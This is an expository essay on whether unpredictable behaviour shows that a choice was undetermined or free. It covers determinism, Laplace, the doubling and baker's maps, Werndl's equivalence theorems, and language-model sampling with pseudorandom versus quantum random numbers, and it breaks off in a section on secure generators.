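# Unpredictability, indeterminism and free choice: whether behaviour can show that a choice was open

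## Three questions about a choice: was it predictable, was it determined, was it controlled?

Free will, in the usual philosophical sense, is a significant kind of control over one's own actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) traces disputes through every period of Western philosophy about what this control consists in, whether anybody has it, and whether anybody could have it if the past and the laws of nature left only one future possible. Unpredictable behaviour comes up in these disputes because it looks like evidence of free will. If nobody could have predicted what a person would do, perhaps nothing had settled it beforehand, and if nothing had settled it, perhaps the person was free.

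In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, the philosopher Christian List mentions having had tea rather than coffee one morning. We can ask three separate questions about this choice. Could anyone have predicted it? Did the state of the world before breakfast, together with the laws of nature, leave any possibility except tea? And did List control the choice, in whatever way makes a choice one's own?

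The answer to one of these questions need not settle the others. Suppose a flatmate has watched List pick tea on two hundred mornings. The flatmate correctly predicts tea without any opinion about the laws of nature, while a guest who arrived the night before has no idea what List will drink. The choice is predictable to the flatmate but not to the guest, yet whether its causes determined it doesn't depend on which of them is watching. The flatmate's success doesn't reduce List's control either, since people who know what they like are often easy to predict.

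### What determinism claims

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. The state must be complete because distant things can influence a choice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, a woman called Mary looks up at night, notices the blue light of the star Sirius and decides to stay outside a little longer. A month earlier that light had not yet entered the solar system, so someone who knew everything about the solar system at that moment, but nothing about the space beyond, could not have worked out what Mary would do. If no influence travels faster than light, the state that fixes her decision a month ahead has to cover a sphere one light-month in radius.

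Whether determinism is true also depends on how precise the laws of nature are. Peter van Inwagen, an American philosopher who argues that determinism would rule out free will, made this point in his 1975 paper *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*. If every law were as vague as "momentum is pretty nearly conserved", determinism would be false, because the laws would allow the same state to continue in more than one way.

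Indeterminism is the denial of determinism. It requires only that, at least once, the same past and laws allow more than one future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a world that is deterministic except that, once in a thousand years, particles appear from nowhere somewhere in a region with a radius of a thousand light years. Determinism is false in that world, but almost every human decision would still follow from earlier conditions, and anyone who worried about free will would have the same reasons to worry. Showing that indeterminism holds somewhere in nature therefore does not show that a particular choice was undetermined.

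Van Inwagen (2009), in *The Powers of Rational Beings*, illustrates the difference between indeterminism and determinism with drawings of a road. Jane is deciding whether to tell all or continue a life of deception, and it seems to her that she is at a fork. If the world is indeterministic at that point, the road divides. If determinism is true, only one branch connects to her road. The other stops just short of it, and she could reach it only by a miracle, meaning an event that breaks the laws of nature. From across the room, the second drawing also looks like a fork. Van Inwagen observes that people see very few of the causes at work in any situation, and causes in Jane's brain may already have ruled out one of the futures she is weighing. Her uncertainty about what she will do is therefore compatible with both determinism and indeterminism.

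### Laplace's calculator

Unlike determinism, predictability depends on an observer. A system is predictable for an observer with given information and computing power if that observer can say in advance what the system will do.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace did much to tie predictability and determinism together. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902), he imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and is vast enough to do the calculation. For it "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Laplace took astronomy as his model. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body and announced that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then computed how far Jupiter and Saturn would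 disturb its path, and the comet came back. Laplace held that the path of a molecule of air is as certain as the orbit of a planet, and that the only difference between them comes from human ignorance.

Laplace's imagined intelligence has all the information and computing power it needs, so it could fail to predict the future only if the present did not fix it. For this intelligence, a future is predictable exactly when it is determined. A reader could easily conclude that "determined" and "predictable" mean the same thing, but Laplace did not extend the point to people, who "will always remain infinitely removed" from such an intelligence.

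The physics of Laplace's day did not establish the conclusion either. In *Was physics ever deterministic?*, van Strien (2021) argues that for physicists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, determinism was often an expectation rather than an established result, and that they were far from deriving all phenomena from equations of motion. Laplace's sentence also leaves out the velocities of the bodies, which the calculation requires. The Jesuit mathematician Roger Boscovich had included them in a version of the idea published in 1758, and had made an exception for motions that arise from "arbitrary will". According to van Strien, Laplace's version became widely known only after the physiologist Emil Du Bois-Reymond discussed it in a lecture in 1872.

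The confusion between determinism and predictability has persisted, and as late as 1982 Karl Popper defined determinism in terms of predictability. Allori and Bricmont (2025), in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, quote a lecture in which the mathematician James Lighthill moved within one sentence from false beliefs about the predictability of Newtonian systems to their determinism, as if later work on unstable motion had refuted both, when it had refuted only the beliefs about predictability.

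### Chance and ignorance

Laplace's view of probability follows from the same picture. Suppose there are three urns, A, B and C, one holding only black balls and the other two only white. Somebody who knows only this should give a probability of 1/3 to drawing a black ball from C. If they learn that A holds white balls, they should raise the probability to 1/2, and if they learn that B does too, they should raise it to 1. The contents of the urns haven't changed, so the probabilities measure what the person knows. Laplace thought all probabilities were of this kind.

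An objective chance, by contrast, is a feature of the world and not just a measure of someone's ignorance. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, a radium atom has a one-half chance of decaying within about 1,600 years, and even Laplace's calculator, given a full description of the atom, could not make a better prediction. Many philosophers conclude that objective chances between 0 and 1 can exist only if determinism is false, but others disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of views on which laws summarize patterns in events, so deterministic and stable statistical laws can both hold in the same world. On such a view, an objective chance does not prove indeterminism, and anyone arguing from chance to an open future must make the stronger claim that the complete past left the outcome unsettled.

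### Where prediction and determinism part

If an observer could derive everything that came afterwards from the complete earlier state and the laws, without guessing, that would demonstrate determinism, because the derivation would show that the state and laws together fix the outcome. No observer has ever been in this position. Ordinary successful predictions give weaker support. For instance, when experimenters control the starting conditions of a coin toss closely enough, the coin lands the same way each time, as one would expect if those conditions settle the result.

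Failure to predict a choice doesn't show that the choice was undetermined, because prediction can fail for many other reasons. The observer may lack computing power, precise knowledge of the starting state, or knowledge of the laws. As Allori and Bricmont remark, the planets moved according to the law of gravitation long before anyone discovered it. In chaotic systems, a tiny error in the starting state grows until the forecast is worthless. Even a predictor of unlimited capacity faces difficulties if it is part of the world it has to predict.

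All four combinations are therefore possible. The table depends on three assumptions: the observer is an ordinary, well-equipped physicist, comets and coins follow Newtonian mechanics, and quantum chances are objective and undetermined.

| | Predictable for the physicist | Unpredictable for the physicist |
|---|---|---|
| **Determined** | The return of Halley's comet | The fall of a coin that somebody tosses by hand |
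| **Undetermined** | The decay of at least one atom in a gram of radium within the next second | Whether a single photon passes through a half-silvered mirror or bounces off it |

The lower left cell is the surprising one. Each radium atom has a chance of about 1.4 in 100 billion of decaying in a given second, and nothing settles in advance whether it will. But a gram contains so many atoms that on average some 37 billion of them decay every second. If the atoms decay independently, the probability that none does is roughly *e* to the power of minus 37 billion. The physicist can therefore predict with complete confidence that at least one atom will decay in any given second, and will never be wrong in practice, although the past did not strictly guarantee it. The photon in the next cell, which List uses as an example, has a 50% chance of going either way, so the physicist can only guess.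 The two events are equally undetermined and differ only in the size of the chance.

For the same reason, reliable behaviour in a person does not show that their choices are determined. In List's tea example, the chance of choosing tea could have been 99.9% each morning rather than 100%, and the flatmate would not have noticed the difference.

In *Determinism and predictability*, the physicist van Kampen (1991) went further and held that Laplace's determinism has no real content because nobody could ever verify or falsify it, whereas predictability can be examined case by case and by degrees. That conclusion is too strong. Determinism depends on what the laws are, as van Inwagen's vague laws show, so evidence about the laws is evidence about determinism, though it is seldom conclusive. But van Kampen's objection does count against trying to settle whether determinism is true by checking whether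 predictions come true.

### Control, and who believes what

Control is the hardest of the terms to define without taking sides. Roughly, an agent controls a choice by settling which option is taken, in the way free will requires, and theories differ on what this involves. Thomas Hobbes and later writers in the same tradition thought it enough that people act on their strongest desires without external constraint. On this view, a prisoner behind a locked door is unfree because choosing to leave would not get them out, while someone who prefers to stay in an unlocked room is free even if that preference had causes. Critics such as Thomas Reid replied that free agents must also be able to *will* otherwise, and that the agents themselves, not merely their desires, must cause their choices. List requires that the agent act on intentions, have real alternatives, and bring the action about through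 those intentions.

Compatibilism is the view that free will is possible even if determinism is true. In a late 2020 survey of academic philosophers, 59.2% of those who answered the question accepted compatibilism or leaned toward it (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*).

Incompatibilism is the view that free will is impossible if determinism is true. Incompatibilists can disagree about whether people have free will, and Bourget and Chalmers did not list incompatibilism as a separate answer. Libertarians are incompatibilists who hold that free will requires indeterminism and that people have it; 18.8% of respondents chose this answer. Free will sceptics, who deny that people have free will, made up 11.2%. Some sceptics believe that determinism is true and rules out free will, while others think people would lack free will whether or not determinism is true. Counting all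 the sceptics as incompatibilists, which is nearly right, brings the incompatibilist share to about 30%. Another 11.4% gave some other answer.

These percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because respondents could endorse more than one answer. Of the 7,685 philosophers Bourget and Chalmers approached, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey, so the figures describe the minority who chose to respond, in a mostly English-speaking profession. Bourget and Chalmers decline to treat a majority as a guide to the truth.

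### The dilemma

The traditional problem consists of two short arguments, one for each possibility.

- If determinism is true, every act follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world before the agent was born. Nobody controls the laws or that past. So nobody controls what follows from them, acts included.
- If determinism is false, and an act is among the undetermined events, then nothing beforehand settles that it will happen, and that includes the agent's character and reasons. It seems to happen by chance. So nobody controls it either.

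Philosophers call the argument from determinism the consequence argument, and van Inwagen is its best-known defender. He calls a fact untouchable if no human being could ever do anything about it, whatever they knew and however lucky they were. The extinction of the dinosaurs is untouchable, but the contents of a locked safe are not, because someone could open it by guessing the combination. The argument depends on the principle that if *p* is an untouchable fact, and it is also an untouchable fact that if *p* then *q*, then *q* is untouchable. The remote past and the laws of nature are untouchable, and if determinism is true they entail every act, so by this principle every act is untouchable too.

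Compatibilists have to reject the principle, and van Inwagen finds it hard to see how anyone could. They usually respond by questioning what it means for a future to be open. On one traditional account, a future is open to a person if it would come about were the person to choose it. In that sense List could have had coffee even in a deterministic world, because he would have had it if he had chosen it. Incompatibilists reply that if the past had already ruled out that choice, coffee was never really available. Much of the disagreement is about whether this reply is fair.

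The argument from indeterminism is just as much a problem for libertarians. Allori and Bricmont imagine a writer with a 40% chance of typing one sentence and a 60% chance of typing another. The future is open, but their hard determinist says that which sentence appears depends on the laws, not on the writer. This is the basis of the luck objection, which holds that an undetermined choice is an accident that happens to the agent. List denies that an undetermined choice must be random, because a person can have several options and still take one of them for a reason. Whether this reply shows that the agent has control depends on what, if anything, the agent contributes beyond the chances.

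Van Inwagen, in a passage reproduced in Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012), calls the arguments on both sides "seemingly unanswerable". Sceptics accept both and conclude that there is no free will. Most people find that conclusion hard to accept. In *Free will*, Galen Strawson (2011) considers the argument against ultimate moral responsibility very strong, but observes that the experience of choosing keeps convincing people that they are responsible, and that no argument seems to weaken this conviction.

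Arguing from unpredictable behaviour to free choice therefore takes two inferences. The first is that a choice nobody could predict was undetermined, and the second is that the agent controlled it because it was undetermined. Each of these cases tests at least one of the inferences: a chaotic map, a program fed with random numbers, a device that acts contrary to its predictor's forecast, a quantum measurement, a fruit fly, a brain that nobody can copy, a choice replayed a thousand times and a tie broken at random.

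## A chaotic map that produces the same record as a coin

We can call a hand-tossed coin determined only if we assume that Newtonian mechanics governs it, and someone could object that chance may play a part in so complicated an event. The doubling map avoids this objection because it is a rule of arithmetic with no chance in it. It can still produce a record with exactly the probabilities of a fair coin. We can therefore use it to test whether unpredictable behaviour implies an undetermined choice, in a case where we already know that the behaviour is determined.

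Take a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Double it, and if the result is 1 or more, drop the whole part. Then do the same to the new number, and so on. In symbols, T(x) = 2x mod 1. An observer does not see the numbers, only a record: 0 when the current number is below one half, and 1 otherwise. This is what happens from a start of 0.3:

| Doublings so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
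| Number | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Record | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After five doublings the number is 0.6 again, so 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 repeat forever. The record is a single 0 followed by 1001 over and over.

### Why the record has the statistics of coin tosses

The record is the starting number written in binary. Binary places after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on, so 0.3 is written 0.010011001... The first digit is 1 exactly when the number is at least one half, so it matches the first entry in the record. Doubling moves the point one place to the right, as multiplying by ten does in decimal, and dropping the whole part deletes the digit that crossed the point. The old second digit is now the first, and it gives the next entry. The starting number therefore contains the whole record before the first doubling.

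Suppose somebody picks the starting number uniformly, so that the probability that it falls in any stretch of the interval equals the length of that stretch. Half of all numbers have 0 as their first digit, half of those have 0 as their second, and so on. The numbers whose record opens with 0100, for example, run from 0.25 up to 0.3125, which is one sixteenth of the interval, and each of the other fifteen four-digit openings also takes up one sixteenth. In general, each of the 2ⁿ possible openings of length *n* has probability 1/2ⁿ, just as it would if the digits came from *n* tosses of a fair coin. Nolland (2025) points out in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts* that this match is exact.

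Suppose one closed box runs the doubling map from a uniformly chosen number, and another contains a device whose every toss has an objective chance of one half. A strip with a thousand digits comes out of one of them. Whatever the digits are, either box had a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ of producing them. By Bayes's theorem, an observer who thought the two boxes equally likely before reading the strip should still think so afterwards, however long the strip is. Similarly, if List had chosen between tea and coffee in such a pattern for a thousand mornings, his flatmate could not have concluded from the pattern that nothing had settled the choices beforehand.

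A start of 0.3 gives a repeating record because 0.3 is a fraction. From a fraction with denominator *q*, the map can only reach other fractions with denominator *q*. Only *q* of those are below 1, so it must eventually return to one it has already visited. Some numbers that are not fractions also give records quite unlike a coin's. One is the binary number 0.1101000100000001..., which has a 1 only in places 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. But all the exceptions together have a total length of zero, so a uniform random choice has zero probability of picking one. From a typical start, half the entries are 0 in the long run, a quarter of the neighbouring pairs are 00, and longer strings also appear as often as they would with a fair coin.

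All of the apparent randomness comes from the starting number, so on a computer it runs out. The usual 64-bit format stores 0.3 with a limited number of binary digits, and after 54 doublings none are left. The number is then exactly 0 and stays there. Pseudorandom generators, the formulas that programs use to imitate chance, have to work differently.

### How quickly prediction fails

A motion is chaotic if it is deterministic but unstable, so that nearby starting points eventually lead to very different outcomes. Each step of the doubling map doubles a number, which also doubles the gap between two nearby numbers.

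Suppose a forecaster knows the rule and knows the starting number to within 10⁻¹⁰. After 10 doublings the error is about a ten-millionth, after 20 it is about a ten-thousandth, and after 30 it is 0.11. At the 33rd doubling it passes one half, and from then on the forecast is no better than a guess. The starts 0.3 and 0.3000000001, for instance, give the same first 31 entries and differ at the 32nd.

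Better instruments help little. A measurement ten billion times as precise, with an error of 10⁻²⁰, raises the limit only from 33 doublings to 66. Nolland describes the same trade-off using an instrument that shows which of 1,024 equal cells the number is in. The forecaster can then read off the present entry and the next nine, and each further entry requires twice as many cells. No finite precision is enough to forecast the whole record, but Laplace's imagined intelligence could do it because it would know the number exactly.

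### A reversible version

Under the doubling map, a number determines its future but not its past, since 0.3 and 0.8 both lead to 0.6. The map drops the first binary digit, which would tell them apart. The baker's map keeps this digit by adding a second number, *y*. It doubles the first number, *x*, as before, and halves *y*, then adds one half to *y* if *x* was at least one half. In binary, this moves the first digit of *x* to the front of *y*. If *x* and *y* are the coordinates of a point in a square, the map stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left, much as a baker kneads dough.

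The digits of *x* now list the record from the present onwards, and the digits of *y* list the past in reverse order, so any point on the path fixes the entire history. The map can also describe a physical particle that bounces off several mirrors and keeps returning to the square, each time at the position the map gives. An observer who notes only whether the particle is in the left or right half gets a record with the probabilities of a fair coin.

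A finer instrument gives a different kind of random process, a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next outcome depend only on the present one. Werndl, in *Evidence for the Deterministic or the Indeterministic Description?*, divides the square into sixteen equal cells, so the instrument shows two binary digits of *x* and two of *y*. At the next step the third digit of *x*, previously hidden, comes into view. It is 0 for half the points in the cell and 1 for the other half, so each cell has two possible successors, each with probability one half. Werndl gives a record of eleven readings that the baker's map produces if the particle starts at (0.824, 0.4125). The same readings could also come from a process that really jumps at random among the sixteen cells.

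### Equivalence in both directions

The philosopher of science Charlotte Werndl has shown that such matches are common. A deterministic system under a given kind of observation and a random process are observationally equivalent if they have the same possible readings and give every sequence of readings the same probability. Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, proved two general results:

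- For many deterministic systems, there is an observationally equivalent random process.
- For every random process, there is an observationally equivalent deterministic system.

The first result depends on coarse observation. In a deterministic system, the same state always has the same successor, so nothing would look random to an observer who could see the complete state. Real instruments group many states under one reading. In the doubling map, 0.1 and 0.3 both produce a 0, but 0.1 leads to 0.2 and another 0, while 0.3 leads to 0.6 and a 1. Someone who sees only the readings sees 0 followed sometimes by 0 and sometimes by 1. Werndl considers coarse observation a reasonable assumption because deterministic systems in science typically have infinitely many states and scientists can distinguish only finitely many readings.

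The record also depends on where the instrument's boundaries are. Nolland analyses the doubling map with the cut at one third instead of one half. Call the lower part A and the upper part B. If the last two readings were A and then B, the chance that the next is A is 1/2. If they were both B, it is 1/6. Unlike a series of coin tosses, the readings now have a memory, because the earlier reading carries information about the number's hidden position within B. But this doesn't prove that the system is deterministic, because a random process can have the same memory.

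Werndl proved that for a large class of systems the randomness remains however fine the observations are. As long as the instrument distinguishes a finite number of readings, and at least two, there is always some reading that does not determine the next one. The class includes systems that are not chaotic, such as a point that moves around a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step. In this system, points that start close together stay close together forever. The equivalent random process has a very long memory, and an observer who kept all the past readings could predict the next one almost perfectly. The mere existence of a random description is therefore little evidence of how unpredictable a system is.

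The construction behind the second result starts with any random process, such as an endless series of coin tosses. Each state of the new system is one complete list of outcomes, past and future, and the law of motion shifts the list by one place at each step. The observer sees only the entry for the present moment. This system is deterministic, yet it gives every sequence of outcomes the same probability as the random process does. Werndl calls the construction a "cheat" because the states have the future written into them. *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (Werndl 2011) compares it to arguing that Fred died later because he was fatally wounded at noon.

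Unlike an infinite list of coin tosses, a position in the baker's map has a meaning apart from the record, though the digits of the doubling map's starting number may look like just such a list. The position is where the particle is, and the particle goes where it does next because of the mirrors.

### Systems that scientists use

These results would matter less if only contrived systems behaved this way. According to Werndl's 2011 paper, the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that the deterministic systems scientists use have zero Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy, while deterministic systems that generate the random processes of science have positive entropy. This entropy measures the highest rate at which observations of a system can keep producing new information.

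From the 1960s on, mathematicians found that many deterministic systems in science have positive entropy. One is a ball that moves without friction on a rectangular table and bounces elastically off the sides and off rounded obstacles. Others are models of a gas as hard balls colliding in a container, and the equations that Edward Lorenz introduced to model weather. Many of these systems, observed at regular intervals in a suitable way, produce results with exactly the same probabilities as repeated throws of a die or tosses of a coin.

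The observations that make a deterministic system look like a series of coin tosses are coarse and may be very unnatural. Werndl also proved that, under mild conditions, independent tosses cannot match a deterministic system at every level of precision. In the doubling map, for example, if the range is divided into 1,024 cells, the number can move from its present cell to only two cells, whereas a die with 1,024 sides could land on any of them. Fine observation therefore reveals that the number's present position constrains its next one.

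Markov processes allow for this constraint, and they do match at every level. Each successive grid for the baker's map, however fine, gives a Markov process in which every cell has two equally likely successors. In 1991, the mathematicians Donald Ornstein and Benjamin Weiss published the central theorem for systems that move continuously. It uses semi-Markov processes, which stay at each outcome for a time that depends on the outcome and then jump at random. For any degree of accuracy, say one part in a million, there is a semi-Markov process whose possible histories pair off one to one with the possible paths of the billiard ball. At each moment, the process and the ball are within a millionth of each other, except in a set of cases with a probability of less than a millionth.

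Christopher Belanger objected in 2013 that this exception is more serious than it seems, because two models could satisfy the definition and still differ at regular intervals, which an observer would eventually notice. Werndl, in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, accepts the objection to the definition and would add the requirement that the exceptions be spread randomly. But she points out that for several deterministic models in science, a Markov process matches the model at every level of accuracy without exceptions. One such model is the logistic map, a simple equation that Lorenz used to model changes in temperature.

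These theorems rule out one way of detecting determinism. We can't argue that the observed probabilities are of a kind that only deterministic systems in science produce, or only random ones, because there is no such general division. Ornstein and Weiss made the stronger suggestion that there may be no philosophical distinction between a process governed by a roulette wheel and one governed by Newton's laws. Werndl rightly rejects this. Whether the present state fixes the next one is a question about the system, and its meaning doesn't depend on whether an observer can answer it.

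### Can any evidence decide?

In *The Transcendental Character of Determinism*, the American philosopher Patrick Suppes (1993) began by pointing out that A. J. Ayer and others had confused determinism with predictability. He concluded from the mathematics that a deterministic and a random description of a chaotic system fit the data equally well, so the choice between them transcends experience. Philosophers of science use the term underdetermination for cases like this, where the evidence supports two incompatible descriptions equally.

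Suppes also applied the idea to free will. In *Voluntary Motion, Biological Computation, and Free Will* (1994), he asked how the indistinguishability bears on the classical problem and mentioned a conservative answer, that it has no bearing. In *The Noninvariance of Deterministic Causal Models* (1999), he wrote that "much too much is made" of determinism in discussions of free will. He saw setting goals and finding means to reach them as the marks of free will, and thought both could be studied empirically.

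An incompatibilist has no reason to accept this. If free will requires an open future, and no evidence can show whether the future is open, then people do not know whether they have free will. That doesn't make determinism irrelevant. Suppes needs an argument beyond the equivalence theorems to show that free will consists in pursuing goals.

John Winnie, another philosopher of science, replied to Suppes in 1998 that experience can favour determinism. Suppose we observe the doubling map through better and better instruments. With two cells, each entry looks like a coin toss. With eight cells, the present reading fixes the next two entries, and the third is the first that looks like chance. With 1,024 cells, it fixes the next nine. Each improvement shows that some of what looked like chance was due to differences the old instrument could not detect. A random model still fits at each stage,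 but it is a new one, on a smaller scale. Winnie thought that this succession of models gives inductive reason to believe the deterministic description, which accounts for all of them. Werndl calls this the nesting argument.

In her view, its success depends on which observations one has in mind. If observations can in principle become finer without limit, the evidence will decide between the two descriptions. If every cell turns out to contain further differences, no random process with a fixed number of states can be right, and the evidence supports the deterministic description. If observers instead reach a level below which there are no further states, it supports the random one. Winnie may well have had such unlimited observations in mind.

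Winnie's argument fails for observations that are possible today, because its premises can also be true of a random process. Suppose a particle has exactly 1,048,576 possible positions, each labelled with twenty binary digits. At every step the particle loses its first digit, and an objectively random event supplies a new last one. Scientists whose best instrument distinguishes 1,024 cells see only the first ten digits. As they improve their instruments from two cells to 1,024, they find exactly the succession of models that Winnie describes, but they would be wrong to conclude that the particle is deterministic. Suppes and Acacio de Barros stressed that real predictions are never exact, so they were probably concerned with the choice between deterministic and random models that scientists face in practice. If so, Winnie's reply does not refute their claim.

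### Evidence from elsewhere

Werndl (2013), *On choosing between deterministic and indeterministic models*, does not side with Suppes either, and argues that data about other systems can decide between models that fit the same observations equally well. Galileo's theory of bodies falling on Earth does not predict the orbits of planets, but observations of planets support it indirectly because they support Newtonian mechanics, which covers both. A rival that made the same predictions as Galileo's theory, but did not follow from Newtonian mechanics or any other general theory, would not receive this support. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin had made the general point in 1991.

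Samir Okasha pointed out that if two statements supported each other whenever a single statement implied both, any claim would support any other, since two unrelated claims can always be joined with "and". Werndl therefore requires that a well-confirmed theory, such as Newtonian mechanics, unify the two statements, which an arbitrary conjunction does not do.

Applied to the billiard table, the argument favours the deterministic model, although the equivalent random process agrees with it about every reading that anyone can take. The deterministic model follows from Newtonian mechanics and assumptions about the ball and the obstacles, and similar models have succeeded elsewhere. The random process is just a blurred version of the deterministic model and has no independent support of this kind.

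Indirect evidence can also favour chance. If a well-confirmed theory implied the random description and none implied the deterministic one, the random description would be preferable. Werndl's example is a gas described by large-scale properties such as temperature and pressure. Statistical mechanics can support a random model of how these properties change, but no theory supports the equivalent deterministic system, which is made of infinite lists. Evidence can therefore sometimes settle the choice between the two descriptions, though it may not do so in every case.

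Nolland argues that experiments support Newton's laws only at the scales where people have tested them, and that their exactness at every smaller scale is an additional hypothesis. This hardly matters in a stable system such as a planetary orbit, where tiny differences stay tiny for a long time, but it matters a great deal in a chaotic one. If the baker's square is one metre wide, the 33rd entry in the record depends on differences in the particle's position of about a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom, and later entries depend on still smaller ones. Newtonian mechanics is not reliable at that scale, so its successes with planets and billiard balls are good evidence that the early entries were determined, but much weaker evidence about the fiftieth. To know whether the fiftieth was determined, we would need to know whether quantum mechanics is deterministic, and it has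 both deterministic versions, such as Bohmian mechanics, and indeterministic ones.

Nolland goes further and suggests that the difference between determinism and indeterminism may lie in our descriptions and not in reality. The deterministic description puts the information that selects a particular history into the starting state, while the indeterministic one spreads it over a series of chance events. Where no evidence distinguishes them, Nolland would accept only what they share, such as the probabilities of the readings. This is a reasonable policy about what to believe, but it is incomplete, because the two closed boxes work differently even though all the probabilities of their output are the same.

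Opening the boxes reveals the difference. Anyone who finds a stored number and the doubling rule in one of them knows that its record was determined, even if they can read only the first ten digits of the number and cannot predict the eleventh entry. They learn this from the mechanism, since the record was equally probable whichever box produced it. For the box with the particle and the mirrors, knowing the mechanism shows whether the record was determined, but only down to the level of detail at which the theory of that mechanism has been tested.

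## A program that draws on a formula or on a quantum device

The two closed boxes produced any given record with exactly equal probability, but they only printed digits. A person who picks tea over coffee takes in information, weighs options and acts on a preference. A program that does something similar, with a source of randomness inside it, gives a closer comparison. Two copies of this program could be identical except that one gets its random numbers from a formula and the other from a quantum device. If freedom depends on indeterminism, this difference should matter a great deal, even if nobody can detect it from what the copies do.

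### How a language model draws its next word

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. From the text so far, the model computes a score for every token that could come next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose someone has asked the program what it would like to drink, and the reply so far is "I'll have the". If "tea" scores 2.0, "coffee" scores 1.6 and every other token has a negligible chance, the probability of "tea" is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.6), or about 0.6, and the probability of "coffee" is about 0.4.

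Sampling means picking a word at random with these probabilities. The program assigns "tea" the numbers from 0 to 0.6 and "coffee" those from 0.6 to 1, then takes a random number between 0 and 1. It writes "tea" if the number is 0.31 and "coffee" if it is 0.72. It adds the word to the text, computes new scores and takes another random number. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the scores affect the probabilities. A temperature of 2 halves the scores, which changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, while a temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores and changes them to 0.69 and 0.31. A program could also always take the word with the highest score. It would then need no random numbers, but it would always give the same reply to the same question.

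The random numbers usually come from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed formula that stretches a short number, the seed, into a long series. The same seed always gives the same series. A toy generator might take a seed between 0 and 15, multiply it by 5, add 3, keep the remainder after dividing by 16, and then repeat these steps on the result. A seed of 7 gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on. The series runs through all sixteen numbers before it returns to 7. Odd and even numbers alternate, though the series looks irregular at first glance. Serious generators use much longer seeds and scramble the digits far more thoroughly.

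The other copy computes the same scores but builds its random numbers from photons. Each photon meets a half-silvered mirror, and the device records a 1 if the photon passes through and a 0 if it bounces off. Physicists disagree about whether anything determines the outcome in advance, but we will assume for now that nothing does. We call the two programs the formula copy and the quantum copy.

### What it would take to tell them apart

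Computer scientists use "test" here to mean a program that reads a string of digits and accepts or rejects it. One test for the toy generator accepts a series of ten numbers if odd and even numbers alternate. It accepts every series the generator produces but, on average, only one in 512 truly random series, so a single series is almost always enough to tell the two apart.

Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test accepts them with nearly equal probability. Write G(s) for the string that the generator produces from a randomly chosen seed s, and U for a truly random string of the same length. Then every efficient test D must satisfy

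|Pr[D accepts G(s)] − Pr[D accepts U]| ≤ ε.

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length, *n*. As *n* grows, the permitted difference ε must eventually become smaller than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², and the reciprocal of every other fixed power of *n*. These conditions define security for a family of generators with longer and longer seeds. For one generator with a seed of fixed length, engineers state how many steps a test may take and how small the difference must be. Computational indistinguishability allows a difference in probabilities as long as nobody can find it in a feasible amount of time, whereas observational equivalence, as with the doubling map and the coin, requires the probabilities to be exactly equal.

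If the digits from the two sources are indistinguishable, the conversations produced with them are too. Suppose a critic could tell which copy was writing from its replies. We could then combine the language model and the critic into one program that takes digits from an unknown source, uses them to write replies, and judges which copy the replies came from. This program would be an efficient test of the digits, which is impossible if the generator is secure. The argument holds even if the critic chooses each question after seeing the previous answer, provided that an efficient program could do whatever the critic does.

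The critic may only read what the copies write. Someone who could restart a copy from the same internal state and repeat the question would soon know which kind it was, because the formula copy would repeat its reply word for word, while the quantum copy's reply would usually diverge from its earlier one after a few words.

A critic with unlimited computing power could tell the formula's output from the quantum device's without restarting anything. A seed of 128 binary digits, or bits, can take 2¹²⁸ values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the formula can produce at most that many of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 1,000 bits, or one in 2⁸⁷². The critic runs the formula from every seed, lists the first 1,000 bits of each result and accepts a string if it is on the list. This test always accepts the formula's string, but it accepts the quantum device's string with a probability of at most 2⁻⁸⁷², about 3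 × 10⁻²⁶³. Even 148 bits would be enough to bring that probability below one in a million.

If each draw uses 32 bits, the program uses 1,000 bits in about thirty words. A critic who saw only the words would need a longer sample, because each word reveals only part of the number drawn. "Tea", for example, shows only that the number was below 0.6. The obstacle is the time the search takes. A machine trying a billion billion seeds per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

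Even a tester with unlimited computing power could not tell the doubling map's record from a coin's. The formula copy's record does differ from a coin's, but no tester could find the difference in practice.

### Whether secure generators exist

Nobody has proved that any generator is secure. A computer can check whether a given seed produced a string by running the formula and comparing the result. The search for a seed therefore belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, where "quickly" again means in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* illustrates the difference with the prime factors of a large number, which are hard to find but easy to check by multiplying.

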